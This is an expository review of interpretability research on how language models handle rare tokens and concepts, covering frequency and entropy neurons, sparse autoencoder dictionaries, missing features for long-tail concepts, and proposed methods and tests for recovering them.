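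One neuron in Pythia-410M pushes predictions towards the token frequency distribution, but unexpectedly does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. The neuron makes rare tokens in general more likely, without needing information about any particular one.

The other group, entropy neurons, changes how confident a prediction is with little effect on which token ranks first. These neurons work through LayerNorm, a step that rescales the final activation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that entropy neurons had almost no effect in versions of GPT-2 without that step.

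Frequency information also exists outside the neurons. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traced part of the adjustment in BERT and GPT-2 to a fixed bias near the output. A different group, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models a single direction in the output matrix approximately encodes the frequency of every token. They write the prediction as

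p(token | text) ∝ (token's frequency)^λ × (support from the text)

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on frequency, and it falls as the text becomes more informative. If one token is a thousand times rarer than another, lowering λ by 0.1 doubles the rare token's odds relative to the common one. In this account, a frequency neuron changes λ, while the output matrix encodes the frequencies.

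### Do the plateau neurons store anything?

Liu and colleagues rank neurons by average influence, which favours neurons that make general adjustments over those that store information about particular items. Suppose one neuron holds information about a few rare tokens and changes the loss by 2 on one rare token in a thousand. Its average influence is 0.002. Another neuron that changes the loss by only 0.05 on every rare token scores 25 times higher. Neurons specific to one rare item would therefore mostly rank among those with little influence, just as averaging hid narrowly used weight directions in the curvature study.

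Frequency neurons could also explain why the plateau is missing for common tokens. If a neuron changes λ by a small amount *c*, the loss changes by approximately

c × (average log frequency of the tokens the model expects − log frequency of the actual token)

Suppose *c* is 0.05 and the tokens the model expects have a typical frequency of one in a thousand. The loss rises by about 0.46 if the actual token has a frequency of one in ten million, but falls by only about 0.03 if its frequency is one in five hundred. A few such neurons would stand out in a ranking based on rare tokens and be much less noticeable in one based on common tokens.

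*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) provides direct evidence that influential neurons in the last layer need not store facts. Balogh used a standard attribution method on 20 factual prompts to find the "knowledge neurons" in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons recurred in at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons amplify or suppress information that attention has already supplied. Balogh assigns roles to 27 neurons, including four of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in the same layer. But the prompts tested well-known facts in one small model, so the result does not settle what the plateau neurons do for rare tokens.

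Liu and colleagues do not report how many plateau neurons are also frequency or entropy neurons. They could find out by repeating the ranking with Stolfo and colleagues' control, which blocks changes along the log-frequency direction. If the plateau disappeared, its neurons would mainly be adjusting for frequency. If it remained, they could then check whether any of its neurons raises the correct rare token above other equally rare tokens.

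### What counted as rare

The May paper defined rare tokens as correctly spelled English words below the 50th percentile of frequency. *No Clustering, No Routing* also gives the 50th percentile as its cut-off, but its appendix defines rare tokens as those that occur fewer than 100 times and common ones as those that occur more than 10,000 times. The September paper lowered the cut-off to the 15th percentile and counted everything above it as common. Liu and colleagues say the overall pattern held at other thresholds.

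The September paper put tokens at the 14th and 16th percentiles in opposite groups, though they are almost equally frequent. Much of the common group may still be very frequent, because the top 1 percent of tokens account for about 80 percent of occurrences, according to *TIDE* (2026), a proposal for improving how models handle rare tokens. With only two groups, the study cannot show whether the plateau fades gradually as tokens become more common. Several frequency bands, like those Bayat Makou and colleagues used for copying, would be more informative.

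The September paper also dropped the rarest tokens, below a bend in the frequency curve, because they behaved inconsistently. Excluding them is defensible because *TIDE* found signs in a one-billion-parameter Llama model that the vectors representing rare tokens remain poorly trained. But the excluded tokens are the most likely to need unusual processing, and Liu and colleagues leave open how models handle them.

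Studying only the last layer also makes it easier to find neurons that adjust predictions than neurons that store knowledge. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers tend to predict frequent tokens and that later layers replace many of these predictions with tokens that fit the context. In the standard account of fact recall, feed-forward layers supply information about the subject well before the last layer.

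Rare tokens are different from rare concepts. A model could recall facts about the Conner House without producing any rare tokens, and if tokens aren't filtered by spelling, a rare one may be only a fragment of computer code. The plateau may therefore have little to do with how models recall obscure facts.

### Few neurons, but no proven module

Liu and colleagues use "distributed" to mean that the neurons are not a module with its own attention routes. The same result looks fairly localized if we count neurons, since about 1 percent of one layer's neurons have an outsized influence on rare tokens. Token frequency can also be described as either localized or distributed. It lies along a single direction, but in the Llama and Pythia models that *The Direction of Ignorance* examined, the ten largest of that direction's thousands of coordinates account for only 15 to 34 percent of its squared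 length.

The result also doesn't show that ordinary language models lack modules in general. Earlier research summarised in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found groups of neurons in such models that behave like specialised experts, though nobody designed them to.

The attention results fit the shared-mechanism hypothesis. A plateau of neurons that adjust frequency and confidence for every token, but affect rare tokens most, would also fit it. To test for a separate mechanism, researchers would have to disable all the plateau neurons together and compare the damage to predictions of rare and common tokens with the damage from disabling other influential neurons. The three papers disabled them only one at a time, and Liu describes the findings as correlational.

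## Which concepts a sparse autoencoder gives a feature

Most concepts in a language model do not have a neuron of their own, so researchers look for features instead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model. For 82 percent of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Whether a concept had a feature depended strongly on how often it occurred in the text.

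### Superposition

Superposition lets a model represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks.

Superposition works well only if few features are active at a time, because active features interfere with each other. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√*d*, or 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. If *k* other features are active with a strength of 1, they add noise of about √(*k*/*d*) to the reading of any one feature. With 100 others active, the noise is about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1, and with 4,096 active it is as large as the signal.

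### The autoencoder and its loss

To undo superposition, an SAE approximates each activation *x* by a weighted sum of its dictionary's directions *d*ᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The encoder weights *e*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ determine how active feature *i* is on a given token. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that rises with the total activity of the features. A larger λ therefore means fewer active features and a rougher reconstruction. For the autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, λ was 5. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had already used this method to extract interpretable features from a one-layer model.

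The loss determines how much a feature is worth. Suppose an activation contains a concept with strength *s*, along a direction of length 1 that overlaps with no other feature. Without a feature for the concept, the error is *s*². With one, the loss is (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest when *f* = *s* − λ/2. The feature then lowers the loss by

g = (s − λ/2)²

When λ is 5, the gain is 6.25 for a concept of strength 5 and 56.25 for one of strength 10. A concept with a strength below 2.5 is not worth a feature, however common it is.

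### Searching Claude 3 Sonnet for concepts

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. Many features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

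To find out whether a concept had a feature, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet explained what each feature responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but if it said "especially" Feynman instead, it barely passed.

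This test can miss a feature that ranks sixth or is active on a different token. It can also accept a feature that isn't specific to the concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates it is unrelated to the bridge. Naming a feature after its strongest examples can make it look more specific than it is.

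In the best-known case, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet even in the largest dictionary, researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs.

The researchers then tested how a concept's frequency affects whether it has a feature, using 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and very rare ones seldom did. The chance of finding one followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the concept's frequency. For each of the three dictionaries, the chance reached 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live features, the three curves roughly coincided. They did not fit an explicit formula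 to the curves.

The table converts this rule into occurrences per billion tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | One divided by live features, per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

A rate of 83 per billion is 83,000 occurrences in a trillion tokens, so concepts at the cut-off are still far more common than those in the long tail. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about 10 billion live features to include an entity that occurs 100 times in a trillion tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the layer they studied. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the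 model did.

The count of live features may be too low. A concept that occurs 83 times per billion tokens would appear an average of 0.83 times in 10 million tokens. About 44 percent of the time it would not appear at all, and the researchers would then have classed a feature that responds only to that concept as dead. Some of the 22 million dead features could therefore be working features for rare concepts, although the researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

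Their frequencies are also approximate. They searched for each name with a space on either side, which counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses any reference to a concept that doesn't use its name. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled the model's, so the result cannot show which of the two frequencies matters. A concept might lack a feature because it was too rare in the model's training text for the model to represent it well, or because it was too rare in the SAE's training text for the SAE to learn a representation that the model does have. Specialised SAEs, trained on text in which a rare concept is common, can help distinguish these explanations.

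### Why frequency matters

An SAE's loss is an average over all its training text. If a feature for concept *j* lowers the loss by *g* whenever the concept occurs, and the concept's frequency is *p*ⱼ, the feature lowers the average loss by *p*ⱼ*g*. If the dictionary has room for only *M* features, the loss is lowest when they represent the *M* concepts with the largest *p*ⱼ*g*. If *g* is the same for every concept, those are the *M* most frequent concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the same result for concepts that are either present or absent and whose directions are all at right angles to each other.

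Suppose there are a billion concepts and their frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. Concept *j* then accounts for this share of all concept occurrences:

pⱼ = 1 / (21.3 j), where 21.3 ≈ 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000,000

The 34-millionth concept has a share of 1 / (21.3 × 34,000,000), or about 1.4 per billion. A dictionary of one million features covers only concepts with a share of at least about 47 per billion.

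In this example, the larger dictionary has features for 3.4 percent of the concepts, but those concepts make up 84 percent of all occurrences. The smaller dictionary covers 0.1 percent of the concepts and 68 percent of occurrences. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of what a model represents as it processes text and still lack features for nearly all concepts.

The idealized cut-off of 1.4 per billion is about 60 times lower than the 83 per billion in the table. Dead features explain a factor of almost three. The remaining factor of about 21 could come from a difference in units, because the derivation uses a concept's share of all concept occurrences, whereas Templeton and colleagues counted occurrences per token. The two figures would agree if an average token involved about 21 concepts. That is plausible for SAEs with up to 300 active features per token, but nobody has measured how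 many concepts a token involves.

### Where the idealization fails

The gain *g* varies with a concept's strength. In the example with λ at 5, a concept of strength 10 gives the same total gain as a concept of strength 5 that occurs nine times as often. The gain also depends on which other features the dictionary has. If features for London and for local government already reconstruct most of a borough's activation, a separate feature for the borough removes little further error. Some boroughs may lack features for this reason rather than because they are rare.

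Correlated concepts are another problem, because an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by merging them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If blue and square each have strength 1 and lie at right angles, two separate features have a total activity of 2, while a single feature that points between them needs only √2 (about 1.4). The larger dictionary then has a lower loss but no new information, and the extra features are not available for rarer concepts.

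A common concept can also use up features by splitting across several of them. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Michaud and colleagues show that a common concept could split much further if it varies continuously, like a position on a circle, because an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and narrower features. In one of their simulations, one such concept took up so much of a dictionary of 100 million features that the SAE discovered only 3 million concepts. They could not establish whether real SAEs behave this way. When they also let the strength of the concept vary, which they consider more realistic, a few features were usually enough.

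Finally, training may not find the best dictionary even when there is room for every concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with frequencies from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. They gave each SAE 3,200 features, so according to the idealized argument, each should have learned every direction. Three common designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and a fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The recovered directions were almost all the most frequent ones, although the reconstructions accounted for 71 percent of the variation.

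Unequal frequency cannot be the only cause. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the problem to the encoder, which estimates the activity of all the features in a single step. When they instead solved for the activities separately for each input, they recovered nearly all the directions in their own artificial data, even with long-tailed frequencies. More elaborate encoding does not always help, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that another elaborate encoding method used the noise from superposition to improve its reconstructions without learning the true features.

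### What a missing feature shows

Korznikov and colleagues gave every rare concept in their experiment its own direction, but the SAEs still missed most of them. A missing feature is therefore evidence of a limit of the SAE's dictionary, and does not show that the model has no representation of the concept.

A model that lists all the London boroughs must have stored their names somewhere, but this does not show that each borough has its own direction in the one layer the SAE was trained on. A borough's name could be stored in the weights and reach the activations only in a later layer, when the model is about to write it.

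Leask and colleagues confirmed in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B that small SAEs omit information. They inserted features one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features that closely resembled an existing one tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same thing twice. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, so they captured something it had missed.

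Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that there are probably very many missing features. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Olah compares the missing features to dark matter and suggests that features below some frequency may be impossible to find in practice.

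This estimate assumes that a model has a separate feature for each place it has information about. The coffee shop example shows only that the model has that information.

### Dedicated or composed

Alternatively, some rare concepts may have no direction of their own, and the model may represent them by combining common concepts. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could specify with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. In an essay, Anthropic researchers call this composition and distinguish it from superposition, in which each concept still has its own direction. People often describe both as distributed representation.

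Composition can let a model represent many concepts with relatively few features. A model with 1,000 shared features could form more than 166 million different sets of three, enough to tell apart a great many coffee shops. But two shops with the same attributes would have the same features, so the model would need something more to keep their facts separate.

A sparse autoencoder may lack a feature for a rare concept because it missed the model's dedicated direction for that concept, or because the model represents the concept by combining other features. In the second case, a larger dictionary might never find the "missing" feature, because it would not exist. That wouldn't necessarily mean the model treats rare concepts differently, since it might also represent common ones by combining features.

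Some evidence suggests that a concept with its own SAE feature may be a combination of simpler concepts that occurs often enough for the SAE to store it whole. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE to see whether they were sums of simpler directions. The direction for Einstein broke down into parts that represented scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. But the breakdown is approximate, and Einstein's direction could also contain a part specific to him.

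Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for dedicated directions. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary, and frequent features were more likely to persist. In their view, small dictionaries merge concepts and large ones separate them. One feature in a small dictionary responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise, but the largest dictionary had a separate feature for each. The largest dictionary also had features for music, jazz and John Coltrane, so the specific concept had not replaced the general ones.

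This seems to contradict Leask and colleagues' finding that larger dictionaries combine concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest that too strict a limit on the number of active features causes at least some of the problem. In one of their tests, a feature for words that begin with "a" got worse in medium-sized dictionaries and recovered in large ones, but the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features at a time. Neither study covered the long tail of rare concepts, since even Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary was about 250 times smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Their mathematical argument doesn't cover it either, because it guarantees a feature only for concepts that are more frequent, by some constant factor, than all the concepts left out of the dictionary combined.

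*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model can reproduce a common multi-token name from a single activation in its middle layers. For less common names, that activation did not contain the whole name, although the model could copy the name accurately from the surrounding text. This fits the idea that only familiar entities have compact representations. But the experiment tested whether the activation contained the name's spelling, and a model could have a dedicated direction for a person without being able to spell the name from it.

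### How to tell them apart

The two possibilities make different predictions about the activation for a rare concept, which we can write as

x = Σ cₖdₖ + ru

Here the *d*ₖ are directions that many concepts share, and *u* is a direction specific to this concept. The coefficient *r* is zero if the concept is purely composed, but if the concept has a dedicated direction, *r* is positive and *u* is the same wherever the concept occurs.

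Researchers could collect activations from many texts about one little-known borough, subtract what the shared features explain, and check whether the remainders point in the same direction in held-out texts. A consistent remainder could still come from the tokens of the borough's name or from a shared feature that the dictionary lacks, so they would also need texts that describe the borough without naming it and texts about boroughs with similar attributes.

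Researchers would also have to test whether the model uses the remainder. If erasing *u* stopped the model from producing facts about that borough but not about its neighbours, that would be strong evidence for a dedicated direction. If the model instead represented the borough as a combination of shared features, activating that combination in an unrelated prompt should make it produce facts about the borough. Composition also predicts that the model will sometimes assign one borough a fact about another that has nearly the same attributes.

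Training a larger dictionary alone would not settle the question, because a new feature for the borough could be another "blue square". These tests could also miss the kind of identifying vectors discussed in *Relational Composition* (2024), which models use to mark items and link pieces of information without describing them. An activation for an obscure borough might contain little more than a label that helps later layers find what the model read earlier in the text.

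## Attempts to recover features for rare concepts

By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept that occurs once per hundred million tokens needs a dictionary of about a hundred million live features. It takes less compute to train the autoencoder on text in which the concept is common. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) introduced specialised SAEs, which start as ordinary SAEs and then continue training on text about one subject. If the concept occurs once per hundred thousand tokens in that text, and the same rule holds there, a hundred thousand features should be enough.

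### Finding text about one subject

The method needs a small seed of relevant text. To test it on physics, the researchers took 9,200 tokens from physics papers and searched OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, for similar passages. This gave them 13.9 million tokens for fine-tuning a general SAE. Other researchers had trained that SAE, which has 16,384 features, on activations from Google's Gemma 2B.

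Muhamed and colleagues compared several ways to find passages related to the seed. Keyword search finds passages that share words with the seed, giving more weight to unusual words. Dense retrieval turns each passage into a vector and picks those closest to the seed, so it can find passages that discuss the same topic in different words. The researchers also tried reranking the results by how similarly each passage and the seed would change the SAE's weights.

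Each SAE was scored by how well Gemma predicted physics text when its activations were replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. The specialised SAEs did better than one fine-tuned on the whole of OpenWebText. Dense retrieval beat keyword search, especially on physics instructions, whose format differs from the papers'. Reranking improved dense retrieval only slightly.

Better predictions mean the model uses at least some of the information the specialised SAEs recovered. But the score is an average over physics text, so terms common in physics influence it most.

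The researchers also checked, for each token in the physics papers, whether any feature had it among its ten most promoted tokens. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. However, this test shows only what a feature makes the model more likely to write, and a feature that promotes a rare term does not necessarily respond to the concept behind it.

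The method also depends on having enough text to retrieve. When the researchers trained the SAE repeatedly on the seed, it improved on physics papers but got worse on the physics instructions, apparently because it had adapted to the seed's style. There is plenty of text about physics, but for an architect who appears in only ten documents, this kind of repetition would be hard to avoid.

### A classifier that relies on gender

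The best-known result for specialised SAEs uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its accuracy on the worst of these four groups was only 24.4 percent.

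To correct this, they used SAEs to find the features most responsible for the reliance on gender, and switched off up to 200 of them. They tested both general SAEs and specialised ones fine-tuned on 8 million tokens, which were retrieved using only five biographies as the seed. In some tests they also retrained the classifier afterwards, or started from SAEs cut to an eighth of their features. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, in percent.

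| SAEs | Gender features off | Gender features off, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut to an eighth | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 78.8 | 88.5 |

The specialised SAEs raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points before retraining, but by only half a point after it. The result shows that SAEs adapted to biographies separate gender from profession more cleanly. But gender, nurses and professors are not rare concepts, so the result provides little evidence about concepts that a general SAE misses because they are rare.

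The cut SAEs are more relevant because they lacked many features that the full ones had. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy, so a small dictionary can learn what is needed for a particular kind of text. But the researchers kept the first 4,096 features and dropped the rest, so the missing features were not specifically those for rare concepts.

### Giving more weight to large errors

Even within physics text, an ordinary loss favours the most common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which they had not used in the gender experiment. For a batch of *N* examples with ordinary losses *L*ᵢ, it is

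tilted loss = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(tLᵢ)]

As *t* approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As *t* grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch.

Suppose an SAE has a loss of 1 on a passage about a common concept and 3 on a passage about a rare one. The average loss is 2, and the tilted loss with *t* = 1 is about 2.43. Now suppose a change to the SAE would make the losses 2.2 and 2. The average would rise to 2.1 but the tilted loss would fall to about 2.10, so tilted training would favour the change and ordinary training would not.

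In a test on a tiny model trained on children's stories, with only 64 features and a *t* of one billion, the tilted loss reduced the errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, the tilted loss increased the share of rare tokens among those that features promoted. It also made the features easier to describe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which new passages would activate the feature. Its predictions were better for the tilted SAEs than for the specialised SAE with the ordinary loss, whose features were no easier to describe than the baseline's.

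Garbled text could also produce a large loss, so a large loss is not always a sign of a rare concept. The tilted features tended to be active on more of the text. The researchers describe this as trading precision for coverage, with features combining to represent rare concepts. A tilted SAE can therefore reconstruct a rare concept better without having a separate feature for it.

### Rare features learn slowly

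Nobody has a complete list of the features an SAE should find in a real language model. Artificial data such as SynthSAEBench avoids this problem. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* to test a method designed partly to help with rare features.

Their analysis adds a reason for missing features that has nothing to do with the size of the dictionary. An SAE gets information about a feature's direction only when the feature is active. For an isolated feature that is active with probability ρ, ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η reduces the error in its direction over time τ by the factor

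exp(−ηρτ)

In the artificial data, ρ ranges from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest, so the rarest would take 800 times as long to learn as the most common. Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, narrows such gaps but does not close them.

A natural gradient rescales each update using the Fisher information matrix, the same kind of matrix that K-FAC approximates for a language model's weights. This rescaling cancels ρ, so the factor becomes exp(−ητ) for every feature. The proof assumes that the method's estimates of which features are active stay fixed during the update and match its prior on average.

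The new method, BeFOND, also replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation for each input, in which overlapping features compete. The researchers compare this to working out whether rain or a sprinkler made a lawn wet. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so. They prove that a standard encoder, which assesses each feature from a single fixed projection of the input, generally cannot give the exact probability when features overlap.

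Each method had 16,384 features with which to learn 16,384 true ones. BeFOND did best both at recovering directions and at detecting the rarest quarter of features. After only 1,000 updates, its detection score for that quarter was 0.280, where 1 is perfect. Two versions that learned with ordinary gradients scored lower even after 100,000 updates. One of these kept BeFOND's way of inferring which features are active, so the learning rule probably explains much of the difference, although the researchers tuned each version separately.

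With only 4,096 features available, BeFOND's directions matched true ones with an average score of about 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the best standard design. Halving the number of dimensions from 768 to 384, which makes features overlap more, lowered BeFOND's score to 0.80 and the best standard design's to 0.71.

Better training can therefore recover features that standard SAEs miss. But even the rarest feature in this data is active on one input in 2,000, about 6,000 times as often as a concept at the cut-off for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The rarest feature would have appeared about 1,000 times in the inputs for BeFOND's first 1,000 updates. Most long-tail concepts would not appear at all in a sample of that size.

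On activations from Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND's best single features identified concepts as accurately after about 6 million training tokens as those of a published SAE trained on 8 billion. Accuracy was averaged over 113 classification tasks, so this result does not show whether the method does as well on rare concepts. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long as a standard SAE on the same data.

### Reconstruction improves before features settle

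Small samples can be enough for some purposes but not others. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction with 5 million tokens was fairly close to reconstruction with 500 million, and with 25 million it was very close.

The features took much longer to stabilize. In one design for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of features had a close one-to-one match in the reference SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found stable features, even without considering rare concepts.

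A small sample may contain no examples of a rare concept. A concept at the frequency cut-off for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would appear about 40 times in 500 million tokens, but usually not at all in 5 million.

Ghosh and colleagues tried choosing unusual activations instead of random ones, by repeatedly picking the activation farthest from those already chosen. This did not solve the problem. The resulting features were often easier to describe, but reconstruction was worse. Like the tilted loss, this method favours unusual activations, which need not come from rare concepts.

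Even if two SAEs match closely, both could be wrong in the same way. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more data converge on the same features if, among other conditions, only one set of features gives the lowest loss. If several sets do equally well, SAEs may learn different ones no matter how much data they are trained on.

### When theory guarantees recovery

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, set out conditions under which the true features are essentially unique. Each input must contain only a few features, every feature must be reasonably strong when present, and their directions must be nearly at right angles. Features must also seldom occur together. For every pair of features *i* and *j* out of *n*,

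(inputs containing both i and j) / (inputs containing i) ≪ 1/√n

This last condition is hard for rare concepts to meet. With 10,000 features, the overlap must be well below 1 percent. If nearly every text about a London borough also activates a feature for London, the ratio for the borough is close to 1, though the ratio for London can be tiny because most texts about London do not mention that borough.

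In an experiment with 256 artificial features, the limit was about 6 percent, and recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached it. But the condition is not always necessary. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench is active on 40 percent of inputs, so it must occur with many other features far more often than the limit allows, yet BeFOND recovers much of the dictionary.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their training method finds all the true features. But the proof assumes, among other things, that the features occur about equally often, so it doesn't cover a long tail of rare features. The version they use on real models divides the SAE's features into groups, each with a target frequency half that of the group before. One group might learn "cat" and a lower-frequency group "marmoset".

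The method adjusts each feature's threshold to keep its activity near the target. It also makes a feature easier to activate if that feature responds to fewer than one input in a million. This prevents dead features, but it would also push a feature that correctly represents an even rarer concept to respond to other things.

### Absorption is not worse for rare letters

Rarity does not worsen every SAE fault. One common fault is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. A feature for words that begin with "s" might not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature, which also encodes the first letter. The SAE's sparsity penalty encourages this because the penalty is lower when one feature is active than when two are.

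In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a new penalty to reduce absorption. To check whether it would be too weak for rare features, they compared absorption with frequency for the 26 first-letter features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They found no sign that absorption was worse for rare letters. The rates for Q, J and X were below 0.1, similar to or lower than those for C and S. Across all the letters, absorption rose slightly with frequency, but the ordinary correlation of 0.30 was not statistically significant and the rank correlation of 0.40 only just was (*p* = 0.041).

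This is a small test, and words that begin with Q are not rare compared with concepts in the long tail. Rare letters might suffer less from absorption because it requires a specific feature to take over from the general one, and fewer words that begin with a rare letter are common enough to have their own feature. By the same logic, a general feature for London boroughs might fail on a famous borough that has its own feature but work on an obscure one that doesn't.

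Other factors seem to affect absorption more than frequency does. With the same SAE design, the average absorption rate was 0.19 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.15 in Llama 3 8B, but only 0.007 in Qwen3 8B. Jin and colleagues' penalty reduced the rate in Gemma to 0.07 without worsening reconstruction.

### Does the model use a recovered feature?

If a specialised SAE found a feature for an obscure borough that a general SAE had missed, this would support the hypothesis that current tools miss structure for rare items. Fine-tuning changes only the SAE, so the information must already have been in the model's activations. The result would also suggest that the general SAE missed the feature because the borough was too rare in its training text.

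However, the model might not use that information. An SAE learns features that help it reconstruct activations, whether or not later layers respond to those features. Fine-tuning the SAE on physics papers could produce a feature for their notation or layout. It could also produce another "blue square", a single feature for a combination that the model handles as two separate concepts.

A feature can match a rare concept by chance. Suppose only three texts in a sample mention a particular borough. A feature that is active on a random 1 percent of texts has a one-in-a-million chance of being active on all three. In a dictionary of 34 million such features, about 34 would be active on all three texts.

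Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a related problem in vision models. They matched SAE features to labelled attributes of birds, then edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as from a plain breast to a spotted one. A good feature should switch on when its attribute appears and off when it disappears. In one SAE design, larger dictionaries matched the labels better over most of the sizes tested, but responded less reliably to the edits. Untrained SAEs also matched the labels better as they grew, although they hardly responded to the edits.

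The researchers could run a similar test for language with pairs of texts that differ only in the borough they describe, taken from documents outside the fine-tuning data. They could also fine-tune an SAE on the same text with activations from a copy of the model with random weights. If the same feature appeared there, it would probably reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned.

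These controls test what a feature responds to, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Researchers could run the model on a prompt about borough A and change only the part of the activation that lies along the recovered direction *d*:

x′ = x + (f_B − f_A)d

Here *f*_A and *f*_B are the feature's activity in matching prompts about boroughs A and B. If the feature is specific to B, the change should make the model more likely to state facts about B, and the reverse change in a prompt about B should make it less likely to do so. A change of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect, and so should the original change in prompts where the borough is irrelevant.

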